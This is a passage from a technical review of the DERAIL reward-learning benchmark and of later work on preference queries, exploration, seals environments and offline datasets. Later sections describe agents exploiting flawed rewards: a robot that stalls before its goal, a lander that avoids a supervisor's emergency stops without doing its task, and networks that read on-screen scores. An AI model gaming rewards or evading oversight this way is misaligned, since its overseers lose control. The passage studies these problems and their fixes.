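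DRLHP already draws its queries from the current policy, as QPA recommends, and still struggles on Branching. The difference probably lies in the tasks. A robot that walks slightly better gets slightly more reward, so comparisons of its recent behavior show how to improve. Branching gives no reward until the last step. The extra queries in the experiment by Hu and colleagues also came from old behavior, which can't include a state the agent has never visited. DRLHP_GREEDY stays close to the current policy and still produces new behavior, so its success doesn't contradict their result.

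### Later evidence on query diversity

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, tested QPA directly for this weakness. In one run of a two-dimensional navigation task, QPA and their own method, PB², learned similar rewards from the same four comparisons, and both rewards favored the wrong region. After 20 comparisons, QPA was still stuck there, while PB² had found a way to the goal. This failure is very close to the one DERAIL proposed.

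PB² trains three policies at once. One maximizes the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that reveal which policy is acting, but only while their return is at least 90% of the first policy's. The queries compare behavior from all three.

PB²'s average gains were largest when feedback was scarce, but they were uneven. With four comparisons on the navigation task, PB² had an average return of −211, against −406 for QPA. With ten, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. These averages come from five seeds and vary a lot. On simulated walking robots, the two methods were comparable when every preference was correct, as in DERAIL. PB² did better when the simulated judge answered at random on pairs with similar returns. On the walker, it then reached about 750, against 400 for QPA. Diverse queries seem to help here because they are easier to judge, and DERAIL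 could not show this benefit because its preferences contain no errors.

Driss and colleagues also tested a common way to represent uncertainty, training several reward networks and training each policy on its own network. The networks soon became so similar that this version performed much like QPA.

Another approach is to treat uncertainty as a reason to visit a state. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) plans ahead with learned models and adds a bonus wherever their predictions of the reward, the environment or later returns are uncertain. This directly counteracts the feedback loop. If a familiar state has an estimated reward of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a new one has 0.1 with an uncertainty of 1, adding the two numbers makes the new state more attractive (1.1 against 0.6). On most of the simulated robot-arm tasks, using simulated preferences, UBP2 succeeded earlier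 than the methods it was compared with, including planners without the bonus.

The poor results of DRLHP_BONUS on Parabola and ProcGoal suggest that novelty alone can be a bad guide to exploration. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) restrict the bonus to rarely visited states that resemble those people have preferred, and reduce it over time. This should limit aimless exploration, but it helps little in finding a good state unlike anything in earlier comparisons. *OPRIDE* (2026), which works with a fixed dataset, chooses queries that are informative about the best policy, because improving the reward estimate everywhere may waste comparisons on irrelevant states.

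The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that if a model gives the best response a very small probability, ordinary sampling may never produce it. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a model of reward uncertainty to guide the choice of responses. In tests where a larger model simulated the human judges, their method used fewer than 20,000 preferences to match standard training on 200,000. The gain can't all be due to exploration, because their method also updated the model continuously and changed the training signal to keep it stable.

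Exploration bonuses may be unnecessary under some conditions. Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that with this penalty an algorithm can simply follow its current estimate and still learn efficiently. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

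$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} \le e^{\eta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $x$ the prompt, $a$ the response, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. No response that the reference model can produce ever disappears completely. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 1%, the policy keeps it above 0.36% when $\eta$ = 1. When $\eta$ = 10, the probability can fall to about one in two million. The proof covers tasks with a single decision, and its bound on the total loss during learning also grows with $e^{\eta}$, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is fairly strong. DERAIL's description of DRLHP includes no such penalty, and its policy can abandon an action almost entirely before any comparison has shown whether the action was good.

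## How later research used DERAIL and its companion environments

The seals package combines DERAIL's diagnostic tasks with what *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) calls renovated environments. These are widely used benchmarks, such as simulated walking robots, modified to suit algorithms that have to learn the goal. Researchers seem to have used the renovated environments more than the diagnostic tasks in published work.

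### Removing hidden cues about the reward

A benchmark can unintentionally reveal its reward. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, an agent that merely prolongs episodes will learn to stay upright. If a video game shows the score on the screen, a reward network can learn to read the score instead of evaluating how well the game is played. The renovated environments remove such cues. They also add any missing information that the true reward depends on, since a learned reward can only use information in its input. For the simulated robots, the observations therefore always include the robot's position.

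The Atari games in seals are only partly renovated. According to the project description reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, their episodes have a constant length, but most of the games still show the score.

The *Diagnostic Tasks* page in the documentation for the seals package lists all ten DERAIL tasks, with separate versions of InitShift for the expert and the learner. In June 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the package's last code change as September 19, 2023. The project description still called seals an "early beta" under active development, with more categories of tasks coming soon.

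The diagnostic tasks appear to have had little direct use. A handful of searches found no later paper that reports scores on them, and no work from 2025 or 2026 on reward learning for language models that cites DERAIL. A fuller citation search might find such papers. Developers may also run the tasks the way they run unit tests, without publishing the results.

### Five robots with fixed episode lengths

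When Gleave and his co-authors presented the imitation library in 2022, they tested four of its algorithms on five simulated robots from seals. The standard versions of Half Cheetah and Swimmer never end an episode early, and seals changes Hopper, Ant and Walker so that they don't either. DERAIL's experiments did not include one of the four algorithms, DAgger, which extends behavioral cloning (BC) by having the expert supply the right action in states that the learner reaches. The returns below are averages over five seeds.

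| Robot | Random | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | BC | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −356 | 2,408 | 2,126 | −110 | 1,953 | 2,321 |
| Half Cheetah | −272 | 3,465 | 3,010 | 3,444 | 3,446 | 4,172 |
| Hopper | −60 | 2,631 | 2,671 | 2,675 | 2,243 | 442 |
| Swimmer | 1 | 298 | 294 | 276 | 283 | 289 |
| Walker | −22 | 2,673 | 2,643 | 722 | 2,512 | 2,669 |

Fixed-length episodes make the Hopper scores easier to trust. On the standard Hopper, Kostrikov's team had obtained about a third of the expert's return from a constant reward, without demonstrations. In the seals version, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so the agent can't learn from it. GAIL's return of 2,671 must therefore come from what it learned from the demonstrations.

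The table also narrows down why AIRL did poorly on Ant. In this library, GAIL and AIRL share most of their training code and differ only in the classifier. GAIL did well on Ant, so the shared code evidently works there. The problem more likely lies in AIRL's classifier, its settings or the method itself.

AIRL also did badly on Walker, and DAgger did badly on Hopper. Gleave and colleagues point out that the original papers had not tested these combinations, so the algorithms may not suit these environments. This explanation is less convincing for DAgger, because plain BC scored 2,243 on Hopper without the expert's corrections. The paper reports no results on diagnostic tasks, which are meant to help explain gaps like these.

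The imitation library's warning against episodes of varying length may also reach users of Stable Baselines3, whose developers dropped their own imitation algorithms in favor of the library's. Stable Baselines3 is the successor to Stable Baselines, the source of the GAIL program that did worst in several DERAIL tasks. The paper does not connect the developers' decision to DERAIL's results.

### Datasets on which the reward hardly matters

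Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, examined whether researchers can use standard datasets to distinguish a good learned reward from a useless one in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. They trained policies on 17 datasets from D4RL, a popular collection, using the true rewards, a reward of zero everywhere, or a constant reward equal to the dataset's average.

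The results they report come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with three seeds per dataset. AWR imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much the return after action $a$ exceeds the return the agent expects from state $s$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weighting more extreme. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero, so all actions get a weight of 1 and AWR becomes behavioral cloning.

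| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Maze2D-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On Hopper-medium, training with a constant reward did slightly better than training with the true reward. The data already show a robot that hops fairly well, so copying it is enough. On Maze2D-medium, in which a ball has to reach a fixed target in a maze, the constant reward did worse than acting at random. The ball in that data travels to many randomly chosen places, so the agent needs the true reward to find the target.

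Copying the recorded behavior can't explain the constant reward's result on Hopper-random, where that behavior is poor and zero reward achieved almost nothing. The constant may have worked there because Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls. With a positive reward at every step, longer episodes have higher returns, so AWR favors the actions that kept the robot upright. Shin and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but the other datasets fit it. The constant beat zero on all five Hopper datasets but on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where episodes can't end early. With three seeds, some of these differences may be due to chance.

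A method can appear to have learned a good reward when any reward would have worked. Shin and colleagues trained policies on rewards learned from simulated preferences and rescaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. Their best way of choosing queries scored 94 on Hopper-medium and 86 on Maze2D-medium. A constant reward scored 104 on Hopper-medium and −16 on Maze2D-medium, so only the maze result is evidence that the agent learned something from the preferences.

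Shin and colleagues therefore kept only five of the 17 datasets for their main experiments, those on which a trivial reward had clearly hurt the results. They found datasets containing only expert behavior especially unsuitable. However, with the true reward, AWR scored only 468 on HalfCheetah-expert, compared with 4,096 on HalfCheetah-medium. When the true reward works so badly, getting similar results with a constant reward is little evidence about whether the reward matters.

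The paper cites DERAIL as showing that standard benchmarks with hidden rewards are too easy, because a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough to do well on them. But DERAIL ran no standard benchmarks, and its evidence about constant rewards comes from the two tiny EarlyTerm tasks. The Hopper experiment by Kostrikov's team supports the claim more directly. So do the new results from Shin and colleagues, though partly for a different reason, which is that an offline algorithm can ignore the reward and still do well by copying good data, even if episode length is uninformative.

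### Harder tasks and less reliable judges

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) cite DERAIL as an existing benchmark for learning from preferences but object that it "focused on simple diagnostic tasks". Their own benchmark has four larger tasks. In two of them, a simulated robot has to walk, on two legs in one and four in the other. In the other two, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole.

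B-Pref also drops the assumption that every preference is correct. One simulated teacher always picks the segment with the higher true return, as in DERAIL, and five others each depart from this in one way:

- Mistake gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- Stoc chooses at random according to the formula that DRLHP uses to predict preferences, so it errs most often when two segments are nearly equal.
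- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a segment. A step ten places before the last counts only about a third as much as the last one.
- Skip refuses to answer when neither segment is good enough.
- Equal calls near-ties equal.

Lee and his co-authors tested PEBBLE and a PPO-based version of DRLHP, with ten runs each and settings tuned for every task. Both methods learned fairly well from correct answers but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the one that always picked a winner. DERAIL uses a single, error-free judge, so it could not have shown these differences between teachers.

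B-Pref's tasks give informative rewards throughout an episode, because Lee and his colleagues wanted to keep exploration separate. All its comparisons are between segments of equal length. A method could therefore do well on B-Pref and still fail on Branching, which gives a reward only at the end of a ten-step path, or on EarlyTerm, where such comparisons provide no information.

*DERAIL* presents simple tasks as a complement to realistic ones, and its experiment with an exploration bonus illustrates what they add. The bonus helped on Branching but hurt on ProcGoal. On a walking robot, a single return would have combined both effects, and they might have canceled out.

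Sam Toyer, one of DERAIL's authors, was also the first author of *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020). The paper points out that most simulated robot benchmarks have a trivial goal, usually just to run forward, and starting positions that hardly vary. As a result, they are unrealistic because they test imitation in practically the same setting in which the expert gave the demonstrations. MAGICAL tests the harder problem of carrying out the expert's intention in a different setting. DERAIL's InitShift and ProcGoal tasks test narrow versions of that problem.

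### Whether small tasks predict results on large ones

The DERAIL paper expresses the hope that an algorithm that passes a broad enough set of small tasks will also do well on larger, more varied ones. It does not test this, and no later study appears to have done so.

A rough comparison with the imitation library's results on larger robots suggests that a method's performance in DERAIL does not reliably predict its performance there. The library's AIRL with a state-action reward was among the most reliable methods in DERAIL, but the library's AIRL covered only 9% of the distance between random and expert returns on Ant and 28% on Walker. BC, by contrast, did little better than random on Parabola, DERAIL's only task with continuous actions, but covered between 84% and 99% of the distance on all five robots, which also take continuous actions.

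BC's success on the robots is also evidence against DERAIL's conjecture that BC struggles when a task combines continuous observations, generalization and a series of decisions. Walking involves continuous observations and a long series of decisions, but it may require less generalization because the robots start in similar positions every time.

The two sets of experiments differ too much to show whether programs that pass more diagnostic tasks also do better on the robots. DERAIL took its BC program from Stable Baselines, while the later benchmark used the imitation library's own. The AIRL code had changed since the early version that DERAIL tested, and the settings and amount of expert data also differed. A proper test would run the same versions of many programs on both suites and compare the results.

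A diagnostic task can be useful even if passing it predicts little. Failing EarlyTerm, for example, is a warning if the same fault also harms results on larger tasks, and there is better evidence for this than that passing predicts success.

### Episode endings still distort learning

Two papers from 2026 report problems with episode endings in much larger systems. They are evidence that the fault persists, but not that DERAIL influenced later work, since neither paper cites it.

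Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots. Their reward comes from a smaller policy $\pi$ that they first train by behavioral cloning:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\left(\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\right)$$

where $p$ gives every action the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The reward is positive when the cloned policy favors an action more than chance would.

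In the simulated tasks used by Scherer and colleagues, an episode ends when the robot succeeds. With positive rewards, the robot can therefore earn more by staying just short of the goal and repeating familiar actions. If such an action earns 1.4 per step, waiting for 100 steps earns 140, while finishing earns nothing more. Scherer and colleagues subtract the largest reward found in the demonstrations and clip the result so that every reward is negative. If the largest reward is 2, each step of waiting now earns −0.6, and the robot does best to finish quickly. The idea comes from 2023 work by Watson and others.

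With this reward, the success rate at threading an object through a small opening rose from 14% to 92%. The main experiments do not isolate the effect of the shift, so it is unclear how much it contributed. The shift also suits only tasks where ending the episode is good. If Hopper received a negative reward at every step, falling over immediately could become the best choice.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied robots that learn from a supervisor with an emergency stop. The method starts from an existing policy, subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the supervisor stops the robot, and penalizes large departures from the original behavior.

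To see what the stops do by themselves, the researchers removed the −1 penalty in a simulated moon landing. The policy learned to avoid being stopped and its success rate collapsed, though it should have stayed as it was. The program had treated each stop as a true end of the episode, and losing all later rewards was enough to make the agent avoid stops above all else.

An agent can also avoid interventions without doing the task. In another experiment, the supervisor intervened when the lander descended too fast near the ground. An earlier method, which learns only to avoid interventions, kept the lander away from the ground altogether.

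Pronovost and colleagues fix the problem by changing how the program values a stop. If $e$ is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, the training target for a stopped step changes from $-e$ to

$$-e + \gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of continuing from the next state. For example, if continuing is worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target rises from −1 to 8.9. The agent still pays for the intervention but no longer loses everything that would have followed. This is right for a stop that comes from outside the task. After a crash there really is nothing left to earn, so the program should still count the value of continuing as zero.
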